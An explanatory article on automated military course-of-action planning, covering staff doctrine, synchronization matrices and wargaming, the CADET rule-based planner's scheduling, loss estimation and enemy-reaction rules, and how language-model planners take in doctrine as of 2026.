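# Automated military course-of-action planning: guarantees, suboptimal plans and checks against expert judgement

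## How military staffs turn a concept into a plan

Automated course-of-action planning uses software to help a military headquarters turn a commander's broad idea into a detailed plan before an operation, and test that plan against what the enemy might do. A course of action (COA) is one candidate way for a force to carry out its mission. It starts as an outline made up of a few paragraphs and a drawing on a map. If the commander picks it, it becomes a timetable of several hundred tasks spread over every unit in the force. The US Army was trying out programs for this work around 2000, and in 2025 and 2026 the US military also began to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

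### From mission to orders

The US Army teaches its officers a fixed planning sequence, the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, compares it to a weapon that takes a whole crew to fire, because it works only for people who have trained to use it. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the process into seven steps. In the first, receipt of mission, the headquarters gathers its maps and orders and works out how much time it has.

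Mission analysis comes next. The staff studies the order from above, the ground, the enemy and its own forces, and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models do this step, lists what the staff has to produce. The staff must find the tasks that the order names and those it only implies (an order to take a ridge beyond a river implies a river crossing). It must separate facts from assumptions, note what higher command requires or forbids, identify what the commander still needs to know, set out the risks, and restate the mission in one sentence. A mistake here is serious because every later step builds on the analysis. If the staff records a guess about the enemy as a fact, for example, later planners have no reason to question it.

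In COA development, the staff then works out several different ways of doing the mission. In COA analysis, which soldiers call wargaming, the staff works through each of them in detail as it would unfold in the coming fight. In COA comparison, the staff compares the results against agreed criteria. The commander then approves one COA, and the staff writes the orders. Other armed forces work in much the same way. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, by Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who work in South Korean defence research and academia, describes planning as mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis and COA decision.

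### The sketch and the statement

After developing a course of action (COA), the staff records it in a sketch and a statement for use in wargaming. The COA sketch shows the manoeuvre on a map, with boundaries between units, routes of advance, objectives, and known or suspected enemy positions. The COA statement describes the course of action in words. Under the U.S. Army guide, the two together must give the who, what, when, where and why for each subordinate unit, and both should be short.

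Either the commander or the staff may write the courses of action. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a commander who personally draws up at least three and hands them to the staff. In the Army guide, the staff does most of the drafting under the commander's guidance, but a commander who is very short of time may dictate a single course of action.

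Either way, the outline leaves many details open. Kott and colleagues give a typical line, "Task Force Arrow attacks along axis Bull", whose purpose is to finish off an enemy battalion. It doesn't specify which road the fuel trucks take, when the artillery has to shift its fire, how many vehicles the task force will lose, or what the enemy's neighbouring battalion does in the meantime. Someone has to fill in these details for every line of the outline so that the pieces fit together in time.

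### The synchronization matrix

Staffs record the filled-in plan in a synchronization matrix, a timetable with time periods as columns and functions such as manoeuvre, fires and supply as rows. In the small invented example below, a brigade of three battalions has to cross a river and take a ridge on the far side. H is the hour the attack begins.

| | H−3 to H | H to H+3 | H+3 to H+6 | H+6 to H+9 |
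|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enemy (assumed)** | One battalion holds the east bank | Guns shell the crossing site | Reserve battalion drives down the north road | Survivors withdraw to the ridge |
| **Manoeuvre** | 1st Battalion moves up to the west bank | 1st Battalion crosses in boats and clears the far bank | 2nd Battalion crosses the bridge and blocks the north road | 3rd Battalion crosses and attacks the ridge |
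| **Fires** | Artillery hits enemy observation posts | Artillery hits the enemy guns | Artillery hits the north road | Artillery hits the ridge |
| **Engineers** | Bridging equipment moves forward | Engineers build the bridge | Engineers keep the bridge open | Engineers start a second bridge |
| **Intelligence** | Drones look for the enemy guns | Drones watch the north road | Drones watch the ridge | Drones look for fresh reserves |
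| **Supply** | Trucks stockpile shells | Boats carry ammunition across | Trucks refuel 2nd Battalion | Trucks bring ammunition to 3rd Battalion |

Each column shows everything that has to happen at the same time, and most of the difficulty comes from dependencies between cells. The 2nd Battalion's tanks cannot cross until the bridge is built. The engineers cannot build it under shellfire, so the artillery must first silence the enemy guns, which it can do only if the drones have already found them. If the bridge is two hours late, almost everything in the later columns is late too. A real matrix for a division has to coordinate about 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons, according to Kott and colleagues.

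The staff controls every row except the top one, the enemy's. Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang (2021), in *Wargaming*, quote the Army manual's definition of the matrix as showing how friendly forces fit together "in relation to an enemy COA". In the example, the 2nd Battalion goes to the north road only because somebody wrote "north road" in the enemy row.

Staffs do not follow the finished matrix rigidly. *5-27 Synch Matrix*, a Marine Corps University lesson, has student planners use the matrix to write parts of the order. It also warns against tying subordinate units to specific expected outcomes, because a plan whose parts depend too tightly on one another cannot handle surprises. Kott and colleagues also see the matrix mainly as a test of whether the outline can work.

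### Action, reaction, counteraction

In staff planning, wargaming usually means that officers step through their own course of action against an assumed enemy one, with the intelligence officer speaking for the enemy. At each important event they ask what the friendly force does, how the enemy would react, and how the friendly force would respond. This is the action-reaction-counteraction (ARC) method. Marine Corps University's *5-28 WG Worksheet* has planners write down all three for each course of action, along with timings, civilian reactions and the points where the commander will face a decision.

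For the river crossing, the first turn might go like this. The 1st Battalion launches its boats (action). The enemy's guns open fire on the crossing site (reaction). The brigade's artillery fires back at the positions the drones have found (counteraction). The staff estimates the losses, the ammunition used and the time taken, writes the results into the matrix, and moves on to the bridge. Several cells in the table exist only because of turns like this one. In the second column, for example, the artillery targets the enemy's guns because the staff expects them to shell the crossing site.

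The basic method covers only three moves. It does not consider how the enemy would respond to the counteraction, or whether a cleverer enemy would have held its fire until the bridge was half built. The staff also does not always cover the whole battle. The U.S. Army guide offers three ways to divide it: bands across the width of the area, one avenue of approach at a time, or a box around a single critical spot.

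Wargaming also prepares the commander and staff in a way that no matrix records. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What if…?*, the professional discussion during the wargame lets them react quickly later to developments they had not foreseen. Officers who have argued for an hour about the north road will probably recognise trouble there sooner. If software produces the matrix in seconds, they miss that discussion, and comparing the software's matrix with one made by the staff would not show the loss.

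### The most likely and the most dangerous enemy

A staff has time to examine only one or two of the enemy's many options, so doctrine singles out the most likely and the most dangerous enemy COAs. The most likely is the one the intelligence staff expects, given how the enemy usually fights, where its units are and what the ground allows. The most dangerous is the one that would do the friendly force the most harm, even if the staff thinks it improbable.

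In the example, the enemy's most likely course of action is to rush its reserve down the north road as soon as the crossing starts. Its most dangerous course is to wait until two battalions are across, then send the reserve up the south road to destroy the bridge. The plan in the table handles the most likely course well. If the enemy takes the most dangerous one, the 2nd Battalion will be blocking the wrong road and half the brigade will be stuck on the far bank without fuel.

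A careful staff tests its plan against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. Kott and colleagues write that staffs wargame against the most likely "and/or" the most dangerous course, which suggests that many settle for one. The fastest method in the Army guide, for use only when time is severely limited, is to develop a single course of action, with branches, against the most likely enemy course. The same guide calls the intelligence staff's picture of enemy and terrain the "fundamental assumption" under the rest of the plan, and Park and colleagues warn that manoeuvre plans built on a wrong forecast of the enemy may miss their objectives and put troops at greater risk. Staffs also choose both enemy courses by judgement, not by calculating the enemy's best reply to their particular plan, and they don't test the plan against a possibility that nobody thought of.

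### What the work costs by hand

Detailed wargaming for a division typically takes two to eight hours and requires three or four people who know both friendly and enemy tactics well, according to Kott and colleagues. They do not make clear whether the hours cover one course of action or the whole set. Even if they cover the whole set, the time is hard to find. A headquarters should keep no more than a third of the available time for itself and leave the rest to its subordinate units. By a rule of thumb in the Army guide, about half of that third goes to everything from wargaming to the finished order. If the order arrives 24 hours before the attack, the headquarters keeps eight hours and has about four for wargaming, comparison, decision and writing. Testing three courses of action against two enemy ones takes six wargames, which leaves 40 minutes for each if the staff does nothing else in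 those four hours.

So staffs take shortcuts. Guyer and colleagues, writing about Army units, describe wargaming as often misunderstood, or poorly done for lack of time. Soldiers can defend haste with General Patton's remark that a good plan now is better than a perfect one next week, though this applies only if the quick plan is good. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* opens with the remark, and Kott and colleagues quote it in support of their own software, which they do not claim produces optimal plans.

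### Three families of planner

Programs that do some of this work (planners, from here on) fall into three families. A rule-based planner derives tasks, enemy reactions, timings and losses from a knowledge base, which is a set of rules that experts wrote in advance. The main example is CADET, which Kott and colleagues built. A game-searching planner models the battle as a two-sided game and searches for the moves that do best against an opponent who also plays to win. A language-model planner is trained on a very large body of text and writes a course of action from a written description of the situation.

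Each of the three families has limitations. Park and colleagues credit rule-based systems with being easy to interpret, since officers can inspect a rule and disagree with it, but a rule covers only what its author foresaw. Game search is the only one of the three whose mathematics includes an opponent. Kott and colleagues still rejected it, because the methods they looked at handled movement and firing well but not tasks such as coordination between units, and because a program that computes its own strategy is hard to hold to the one the commander has chosen. Language models accept ordinary staff documents and can write about nearly any kind of task, but they can produce a fluent plan without ensuring that the fuel will last.

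Automated planners also differ in where they start, which matters at least as much for judging them. Some take a human outline and work out the details. CADET is one of these, and Kott and colleagues say its plans depend heavily on the quality of the sketch and statement it is given. Others create the outline itself, as the language-model tools in recent US Air Force trials did. When a tool that works from a human outline produces a poor plan, the fault may lie with the commander's idea. When the tool creates the outline, no officer has thought the idea through beforehand, so a reviewer has to judge the concept as well as the calculations.

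### Where the tools stand in late 2026

The most prominent official programme is the Pentagon's Agent Network, which MeriTalk says was announced on June 25, 2026. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the programme's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners. The software builds on work by Palantir, whose technology underlies the Maven targeting system, and by a newer company, Lumbra. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

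An "option" in that announcement may be much less than a course of action in the doctrinal sense. Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes target options and reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. The department promises rigorous testing, but it published no results with the announcement and does not explain what enemy response an option assumes. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office in charge has since been renamed and that its programmes continue.

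Language models are now also available to ordinary staff. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its internal platform GenAI.mil, which, as Richards and Arrington (2026) note in *The Machine Staff*, applies frontier models to document-heavy planning and logistics. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of these tools plan. Park and colleagues found few public technical details or published evaluations of systems that automate the whole process.

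A commander who receives a finished matrix from such a tool therefore needs to ask whether the software guarantees that the battalions can reach the river on time with the fuel they have, that the plan is good, or that no better plan existed. The commander also needs to ask how badly the plan could go wrong, especially if the enemy reserve comes up the south road, and how anyone could discover before the crossing begins that a plan which reads well is far worse than another the brigade could have had.

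## How a rule-based planner fills in a plan and the enemy's reactions

CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) is a good program on which to try those questions, because its builders published its procedures in enough detail for a reader to follow a task from the commander's outline to the finished matrix. According to Ground, Kott and Budd (2002), in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, work on it began in 1996 at the company Carnegie Group, with money from a federal programme for small businesses. Kott and colleagues wanted officers to be able to change one element of the outline and see the whole plan recalculated within seconds, much as in a spreadsheet. Much of the design follows from that aim, including the parts that look like shortcuts.

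### What the officer enters

The officer first has to put the sketch and the statement into a form that software can process. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes an Army trial in which officers drew the sketch in one tool and composed the statement in another. A third program merged the two, because a drawing rarely shows what a task is for.

CADET takes lists as input. A typical input has 5 to 50 units, each with a side, type, location and strength (1.00 for a full battalion, 0.80 for a company that has lost a fifth of its strength). It also has 50 to 500 map items, such as objectives, boundaries and the stretches of passable ground that make up the terrain network, along with 2 to 20 high-level tasks and 2 to 20 timing constraints between them. The tasks include the enemy's. If the staff expects the enemy reserve on the north road, an officer enters that as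 a task, and CADET accounts for it in the plan.

### The planning loop

Kott and colleagues could not plan the tasks first and schedule them afterwards, because each decision affects the others. A battalion that takes a longer road to stay out of sight burns more fuel, may need a refuelling stop and arrives later. If it arrives a few minutes after the enemy rather than before, it has to attack ground that it would otherwise have defended. So CADET cycles through planning, scheduling, routing and estimating losses, doing a little of each at a time.

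The program starts each round by choosing the task with the least flexible timing or the one its rules rank highest, which generally puts the main attack ahead of supporting ones. If the task is too broad for a unit to carry out directly, a rule from the knowledge base expands it into smaller tasks, a method called hierarchical task network planning. During the expansion, the program projects where the units will be, and in what condition, at the earliest moment the task could begin. It lists the units that could do the job and finds a route with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a network. The user can choose whether the program looks for the fastest route or the one best hidden from the enemy.

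The program then narrows the permitted times of the new tasks. To schedule a task, it takes the first suitable unit on its list, tries each start time from the earliest to the latest, and books the first one at which the unit is free and can finish in time. If no start time works, it tries the next unit. Each booking also records fuel, ammunition and losses, so the unit begins its next task with less strength and fewer supplies. Kott and colleagues had planned a more elaborate search for good schedules but dropped it, partly for speed and partly because users found the simpler results easier to understand.

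After adding 10 to 20 tasks, about 5 per cent of a finished plan, CADET collects everything it has not yet expanded or booked and begins another increment. The developers found that much larger and much smaller increments both gave worse plans. A large increment commits the plan to many tasks before the program has worked out their consequences. The developers do not explain why very small increments also do worse.

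About 20 seconds later, on a mid-range laptop of the time, the officer had a plan of up to 500 actions with routes, timings, supplies and losses. Users could also stop the program after every ten tasks or so and correct it. They typically did this a few times, grew confident in the results, and from then on let it run to the end.

### A timing constraint worked through

In an example constraint from Kott and colleagues, a task called Seize must start between 30 minutes and two hours before a task called Secure. Seizing an objective means taking it by force, and securing it means making it safe against a counter-attack. CADET stores a range of possible start times for each task and uses the constraint to narrow that range. The clock times below are invented.

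| | Seize can start | Secure can start |
|---|---|---|
| As entered | H+1:00 to H+3:00 | H to H+4:00 |
| After applying the constraint | H+1:00 to H+3:00 | H+1:30 to H+4:00 |
| After a late bridge delays Seize | H+2:30 to H+3:00 | H+3:00 to H+4:00 |

In the second row, Secure can start no earlier than H+1:30, which is 30 minutes after the earliest Seize. The constraint alone would let it start as late as H+5:00, two hours after the latest Seize, but Secure's original range ends at H+4:00, and the program keeps only the overlap. It then follows every other constraint attached to Secure and trims the ranges of the tasks linked to it, so a late bridge in one cell of the matrix can delay tasks several columns away.

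Suppose the commander has also ordered that Secure start by H+2:45. If the bridge is on time, Secure can start at any point from H+1:30 to H+2:45. A late bridge pushes the earliest possible start to H+3:00, 15 minutes after the deadline, so the plan is infeasible.

Ground and colleagues learned from users that a commander who wants two attacks to start together usually means the first contact with the enemy, and cares much less about when the vehicles leave their assembly areas. CADET therefore gives each task an anchor point. For Seize, this is the first movement inside the area to be seized, and the program delays that moment until the necessary preparatory tasks have ended.

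### Estimating losses

When units fight, CADET estimates what each side loses. For an attack, Kott and colleagues publish this formula for the attacker's losses of personnel:

attacker's losses = K × a × (D × t × d ÷ A)^0.41

A is the attacker's strength and D is the combined strength of the units under attack. The multiplier t represents terrain, a and d represent the posture of the attacker and defender (such as dug in or on the move), and K sets the scale. The formula for the defender's losses raises the same bracket to the power −0.41 and has d instead of a in front, so these losses fall as the defender grows stronger relative to the attacker. Equipment losses are a constant multiple of personnel losses.

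For example, a brigade might expect to find one enemy battalion on a ridge. After adjusting for terrain and posture, the defender is half as strong as the attacker, so the bracket is 0.5, and 0.5 to the power 0.41 is about 0.75. If K × a is 4 per cent (an invented figure), the brigade's predicted losses are 3 per cent of its soldiers. If the intelligence staff has missed a second battalion of the same strength, the bracket is 1 and the predicted losses are 4 per cent. Doubling the enemy's strength raises the brigade's predicted losses by a third and cuts the defenders' loss rate by a quarter. For the brigade's predicted losses to double, the enemy would have to be about 5.4 times as strong as the staff estimated.

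An officer who looked only at the loss figures could therefore mistake a serious intelligence failure for a minor one. The second battalion might stop the attack altogether, which a loss figure of 4 per cent does not show. CADET warns of unfavourable strength ratios, but it calculates them from the same incorrect strengths.

The formula is based on one by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Ground and colleagues report that Dupuy's version gave results CADET's users did not expect, so they convened panels of serving and retired officers and changed the equations and coefficients until the results matched the officers' experience. This was a sensible way to get the tool accepted, but it means that officers who find CADET's losses realistic are partly recognising their colleagues' opinions, so their approval is weak evidence that the losses are right.

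Dupuy's original method has not predicted real casualty rates very accurately. In *Forecasting Wounded-In-Action Casualty Rates for Ground Combat Operations*, D'Souza, Zouris and colleagues collected data on 291 operations from the Second World War to Afghanistan and tested several methods on 87 that they had held back. Dupuy's method had an error of 1.19 on a natural-logarithm scale, so a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 3.3. Their own statistical model had an error of 0.82, or a factor of about 2.3. They predicted daily rates of wounded and did not test CADET's adjusted version of Dupuy's method. But if CADET's error is close to that size, it would obscure the difference between one enemy battalion and two.

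### The enemy's reaction to a passage of lines

CADET expands the enemy tasks that the officer entered, in parallel with the friendly ones. It also adds enemy reactions, using the same action-reaction-counteraction (ARC) method as a human staff. A task in the knowledge base can include a procedure that generates the enemy's likely reaction. That reaction is also a task, so it can include a procedure that generates friendly counteractions.

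The published example is a forward passage of lines, in which one unit moves up through the positions of another friendly unit and goes on to engage the enemy. Both units are exposed to artillery during the passage. Here the 1st Brigade passes through the 2nd at H+2:15. The planner ordinarily expands this task by having the 1st Brigade march up and take over the mission while the division's artillery suppresses the enemy, shifts its fire and later moves forward.

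The reaction procedure then searches the list of enemy units for artillery within range of the passage point. If it finds any, it adds an enemy task, "artillery fire", which must start 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. That means a start between H+1:45 and H+2:00, and the published matrix has it at H+2:00. The reaction comes before the action that triggers it, as it might in a real battle if the enemy saw the columns forming up.

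CADET processes the new enemy task in the same loop as any other. The task's procedure looks for friendly artillery that could respond and adds two tasks, one to locate the enemy guns and one to fire on them. Both start when the enemy starts firing. CADET reserves units for them and calculates the ammunition used and the losses. Kott and colleagues say the purpose is to prepare counter-fire in advance so that the commander can respond within seconds. However, the rule as published leaves no time between starting to look for the guns and starting to fire on them, which is optimistic unless somebody has already found them.

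An expert judged that an enemy with guns in range would use them here, and recorded that reaction in the knowledge base. The program never calculates what would serve the enemy best. The knowledge base can hold several possible reactions to one task, but rules written beforehand also determine which of them apply.

### Why the chain stops at three

Actions and reactions could continue indefinitely, so CADET stops every chain after three steps: action, reaction and counteraction. Kott and colleagues based this limit on the experience of the officers who advised them. When they then tried longer chains, the extra steps added much more detail, which users did not find valuable. The researchers explain that doubt accumulates with each step, because the predicted reaction may never happen, and if it does, the counteraction may not suit the circumstances. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of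 being right, to use an invented figure, a planned counteraction would be right about half the time and a fourth move about a third of the time.

This is a persuasive reason not to schedule trucks and shells for a fourth move, but a less persuasive reason not to consider one at all, because looking at the fourth move can reveal that the third was a mistake. Ground and colleagues write that US forces have sometimes opened fire in the hope that enemy guns would reply and so expose themselves to destruction. An enemy could shell the passage of lines for the same reason. CADET's chain would end with the division's artillery firing back, so it would leave out the enemy's next move, an attack on that artillery.

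### Why it does not search alternatives

At each step of the chain, CADET considers only one possible reaction, rather than comparing where several would lead and keeping the most dangerous. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a planner would have to explore the whole tree of moves and replies to be sure an action was the best one, and that CADET gives up this assurance for speed and for plans that officers can follow.

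This saves a great deal of time. If each of 20 outline tasks allowed three enemy reactions, and each reaction three counteractions, there would be nine combinations per task and about 12 billion billion for the whole plan. Search methods can discard most of these without examining them, but a program that has 20 seconds on a laptop and must also plan every unit's route and supplies cannot examine many of the rest.

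An older system, Adversarial Planner, did derive enemy moves by search. For each friendly action, it looked for a way the enemy could remove a condition the action depended on, such as the bridge needed for a crossing. In principle, such a program can find a reaction that no expert wrote down. Kott and colleagues decided against it because specifying the conditions and effects of every action takes a lot of work, and because resource scheduling was not an integral part of the system. They also doubted that officers would be comfortable with counteractions whose origin they could not see.

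Computers have become much faster since then, and planners that search have become practical for some problems. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish program that decides where to place the platoons of a mechanised battalion. With 16 platoons and 14 possible locations, there are about 2 billion billion arrangements. For ten platoons, the program simulates about 4,500 promising ones in an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. But the enemy platoons in these simulations follow fixed routes, taken from a 2003 demonstration, whatever the defenders do, so the program compares thousands of friendly plans against only one enemy plan. CADET does not compare alternative plans, but it does generate new enemy tasks in response to the friendly ones.

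### Why it does not go back

Many planning programs backtrack when they reach a dead end, returning to an earlier decision and trying a different one. With a few minor exceptions, CADET does not. If a task cannot start in time or a unit runs short of shells, the program completes the plan anyway, highlights the problem and leaves it to the officer. Ground and colleagues say that CADET also marks a task as questionable and continues when resources are over-committed.

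Kott and colleagues wanted to keep an already complicated program simple, but their stronger reasons concerned its users. They noticed that officers could often work around an infeasibility using knowledge of the situation that no rule contained, or would accept the risk of violating a constraint. Officers made these decisions better when they could see the whole plan. When both sides are fighting hard to win, good plans often lie right at the limit of what is possible, and a program that avoids every limit might discard them. Infeasibilities also often indicated a fault in the commander's outline, which CADET is not allowed to change.

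Those are good reasons for showing problems to the officer, but CADET could still try some backtracking first. Without it, CADET can report avoidable shortages. Suppose it books the 1st Artillery Battalion for a task that the 2nd could have done equally well. Two increments later, a new task appears that only the 1st can reach. The rule of taking the most constrained task first would have prevented the clash if both tasks had been on the list together, but the second did not yet exist. The officer sees a shortage of artillery but cannot see that an earlier swap would have removed it. Most of the infeasibilities that Kott and colleagues encountered were timing problems, and they do not say how many of those a different early booking would have prevented.

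The highlights also show only where a plan breaks the program's model. CADET checks whether a plan is feasible, not how good it is. One published display shows a battalion's stock of tank shells falling from 59 to 31 per cent over eight time periods, and the colours on CADET's supply charts make such a shortage hard to miss. But CADET would give no warning about an attack on the wrong hill if the battalion had plenty of shells.

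### Foresight that is "largely an illusion"

*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) reports that the officers who judged CADET's plans never felt that the program paid too little attention to the enemy. The plans seemed to foresee enemy moves and prepare for them well ahead. Kott, who had led the work on CADET, and Ownby call this appearance "largely an illusion". The program has no mechanism for looking ahead and works backwards from key events that a person put into the outline.

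The program starts with the river crossing and works back to earlier events, but the finished matrix can make it seem to have thought ahead. A commander decides that the first boats will launch at H. A rule attached to the crossing adds enemy shelling around that time. A rule attached to the shelling adds counter-fire and a search for the enemy's guns, and a scheduling constraint could put that search three hours before the boats launch. An officer who reads the matrix from left to right sees drones hunting for guns at H−3, before any gun has fired, and reasonably concludes that the program thought ahead.

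The preparations are still useful, since a brigade whose drones are up at H−3 is better off than one whose staff forgot about them. But the foresight comes from the commander who chose the event and the experts who wrote down what an enemy usually does about it. CADET cannot work backwards from an event that neither the commander nor the experts considered. Kott and Ownby are clear that it does not invent the strategy of a battle, even in a limited sense, and only fills in the details of an encounter that a human has already envisioned. In the Army trial, their colleagues Rasch and others found no sign of the feared "cookbook" plans, all alike, and attributed this to the officers' freedom to draw whatever concept they liked.

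Kott and Ownby list what CADET leaves out, and they consider other practical systems of the time no better. CADET does not reason about deception or concealment, although much of warfare depends on both. In the passage of lines, a well-hidden enemy battery would be missing from the input. The search for guns in range would find nothing, so the plan would include neither the shelling nor the counter-fire. Dummy guns would add both to the plan, and the division's artillery would waste shells on them.

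CADET also does not model emotion, belief or bias, or the errors that people make under fire. Nor does it model how orders, rumours, trust and confusion travel through a chain of command, or how long a headquarters takes to decide. In the published example, the enemy battery opens fire 15 minutes before the passage of lines whenever it is in range. CADET does not require an enemy observer to notice the columns first, or an enemy officer to believe the report or get permission to fire.

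## Doctrine as a store of rules

CADET adds enemy shelling to a passage of lines only because an expert wrote a rule about it. Many of its rules come from doctrine, the procedures and principles that an armed force publishes and teaches. Encoded doctrine is published procedure and expert habit turned into rules that a planner applies. It includes habit because manuals leave a lot to the reader's experience. Kott and colleagues interviewed experienced officers to fill the knowledge base, and some objected that tactical planning was more art than science and nobody should try to automate it.

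### What one entry holds

The knowledge base is a hierarchy of task types, each with its own entry. One published entry covers the scatterable minefield, which artillery lays from a distance. The entry takes a location, a width and a purpose as input and supplies the other details of the task.

| Part of the entry | What it holds for the minefield |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Whether the unit is within range and has enough mines and fuel |
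| Sub-tasks | A move into range and a resupply, if the unit needs them |
| Duration | A calculation from the minefield's size and purpose and the number of guns |
| Resources | The division's artillery if available, otherwise the main attack's own |
| Priority | Higher if the minefield supports the main attack |
| Losses and supplies | Formulas for casualties, fuel and ammunition |

Each task type has a single procedure for generating sub-tasks, with its rules in a fixed order. The developers chose this over writing the alternatives as separate rules and having the program search for the best combination, because they wanted to avoid search here as elsewhere. Some procedures serve many task types. For example, the procedure for advancing along a route produces a different response to meeting the enemy when the unit is trying to seize an objective than when it is making a feint.

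### What encoding buys

Speed is the most obvious gain, since CADET runs a stored procedure instead of comparing combinations of guns, positions and supply runs. Officers also recognise the result, because it follows the steps they learned in training, and they can trace each task back to the rule that produced it.

Stored rules also catch things that people forget. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) lists common errors in planning by hand, such as leaving units idle or assigning support from units that are out of range. For example, officers who wanted drones to watch a target continuously generally left out the time each drone spends on refuelling and maintenance, so they overestimated how long their few drones could keep watching. Once CADET's model included that time, the plan showed the resources that continuous coverage really required.

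### Gaps between the rules

A rule-based planner can offer nothing where no rule applies, and the minefield entry shows how easily such a gap can arise. In the published procedure, a unit short of both mines and fuel gets a full resupply and a unit short only of fuel gets fuel, but a unit short only of mines gets nothing. The entry's written description does provide for more mines in that case, so the error may be in the printed version and not in the program. Still, the developers chose this entry as their example, and the many other entries in a knowledge base could have similar gaps.

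They reply, as they do for infeasible plans, that the officer can supply what the rules lack. This is a fair answer for gaps that break a limit in the program's model, such as a battery without mines, which would probably show up on the supply charts. But if nobody has written a rule for enemy drones attacking a bridge, the cell for that reaction stays empty and the program has no shortage to highlight. The officer has to think of the drones unprompted, while looking at a plan that seems complete.

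### Keeping the rules current

The rules that break tasks into sub-tasks take more work to write and maintain than any other part of the knowledge base, and they go out of date. When Ground and colleagues asked experts how ground commanders would use drones, the experts predicted that commanders would use them mainly to confirm what they already knew or suspected. But younger officers used drones as a primary source of intelligence, so rules written from the experts' answers alone would have been obsolete from the start. The developers traced the mistake to an older generation's experience with Army aircraft that bad weather often grounded.

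CADET addresses this by letting officers in the field add or replace entries by pointing and clicking, without programming. Kott and colleagues estimate that this covers potentially a majority of the task types an officer would need, though not all. Many of the rules for generating sub-tasks need general-purpose code to work out where units are relative to one another and when, and the editor does not support such code. So the rules that take the most work to write are probably also the ones that an officer in the field is least able to fix.

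Someone also has to check the result of any edit. In the minefield entry, the description gives high priority to any minefield that supports the main attack, but the published code gives it only medium priority unless the division's artillery is firing. An officer who relied on the description would misjudge which task the program schedules first. Kott and colleagues used the knowledge base unedited in their main experiment, so the results don't show how well field editing works.

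### An enemy who follows the manual

Encoded doctrine also covers the enemy. According to Ground and colleagues, staffs working by hand usually depict the enemy as a standard formation, fit it to the terrain and move it along the likely approaches. Software that uses rules about enemy reactions also relies on a standard picture of the enemy.

Newer designs apply doctrine through machine learning. Park and colleagues propose training a model on the enemy's doctrine so that it can estimate where unseen units are. In their example, they assume that command posts usually stand on high ground along the main axis of attack and that artillery sits on the far side of hills. The model starts from this template, adjusts it to the real terrain and to what drones and scouts have found, and estimates the positions of the remaining units.

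Doctrine is a reasonable starting point for estimating enemy positions, because large forces fight roughly as they have trained and a guess from doctrine is better than no estimate. Park and colleagues draw observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, so an officer can tell them apart. CADET users can enter an unorthodox enemy plan. But an enemy that wants to hide its guns has good reason to avoid the positions doctrine prescribes, and the map will keep showing the guns in those positions until somebody spots them.

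### Plans the enemy can predict

Some of the officers whom Kott and colleagues interviewed argued that any plan from a computer would be simplistic and easy for the enemy to predict. Fixed rules do make plans easier to predict, because the same situation always produces the same choice. The minefield entry, for example, always selects the firing position closest to where the unit already is. Much American doctrine is public, and an enemy could get the rest of the rules by capturing or copying the software.

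The developers reply that the commander still supplies the concept, and that a fast tool leaves time to try unconventional ones. Rasch and colleagues found that plans in the Army trial did not all look alike, which offers some support, but no opponent in that trial tried to guess them. Staffs who plan by hand are also somewhat predictable, since they learned from the same manuals. The concern about predictability seems strongest for the details that officers are least likely to change, such as firing positions and supply routes. A planning tool could choose at random among nearly equal positions with little loss in plan quality, though CADET's published procedures don't do so.

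### How language models take in doctrine

Language-model planners need no hand-written rules and can take in doctrine through the prompt, retrieval or training. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner in which the user supplies doctrine and the mission in the prompt, and the model writes courses of action that draw on both. Doctrine is then easy to update, because a new manual can replace the old one.

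Doctrine in a prompt, however, only influences the model's answer, whereas CADET executes its rules. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by instructors and students who took part, describes an exercise in November 2025. The model had joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile effects in its context window, the text it can process at one time. It still underestimated how heavily the enemy could fire missiles, and officers had to correct it. They also had to restate the background when the exercise exceeded the window's limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), about as much text as a novel.

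Retrieval avoids that limit by searching a library for relevant passages and giving the model only those. It also restores some of the traceability of rules, since an officer can open the passage behind an answer. But it depends on finding the right passage. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated answers to five tactical questions. The average rating was between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 depending on the model, and the main weakness was the relevance of the retrieved text. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), three of four analysts using a similar system answered all ten factual questions correctly and the fourth answered eight, but they took between 15 and 42 minutes. Both trials are very small, and looking up facts is very different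 from planning an operation.

A model trained on doctrine does not need a doctrine library to consult, which suits a headquarters without a network connection. But nobody can inspect the trained model to read the rule behind an answer, and the model needs more training when doctrine changes.

### The evidence for doctrine-trained models

Park, In and colleagues (2026) give the most open account of such training in *SALUTE*. They collected 8,119 public documents, mostly American doctrine, and used them to train a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It scored 86 per cent on 973 multiple-choice questions about doctrine and defence news, up from 72 per cent before the training. GPT-5, a general model from 2025 without such training, scored 92 per cent.

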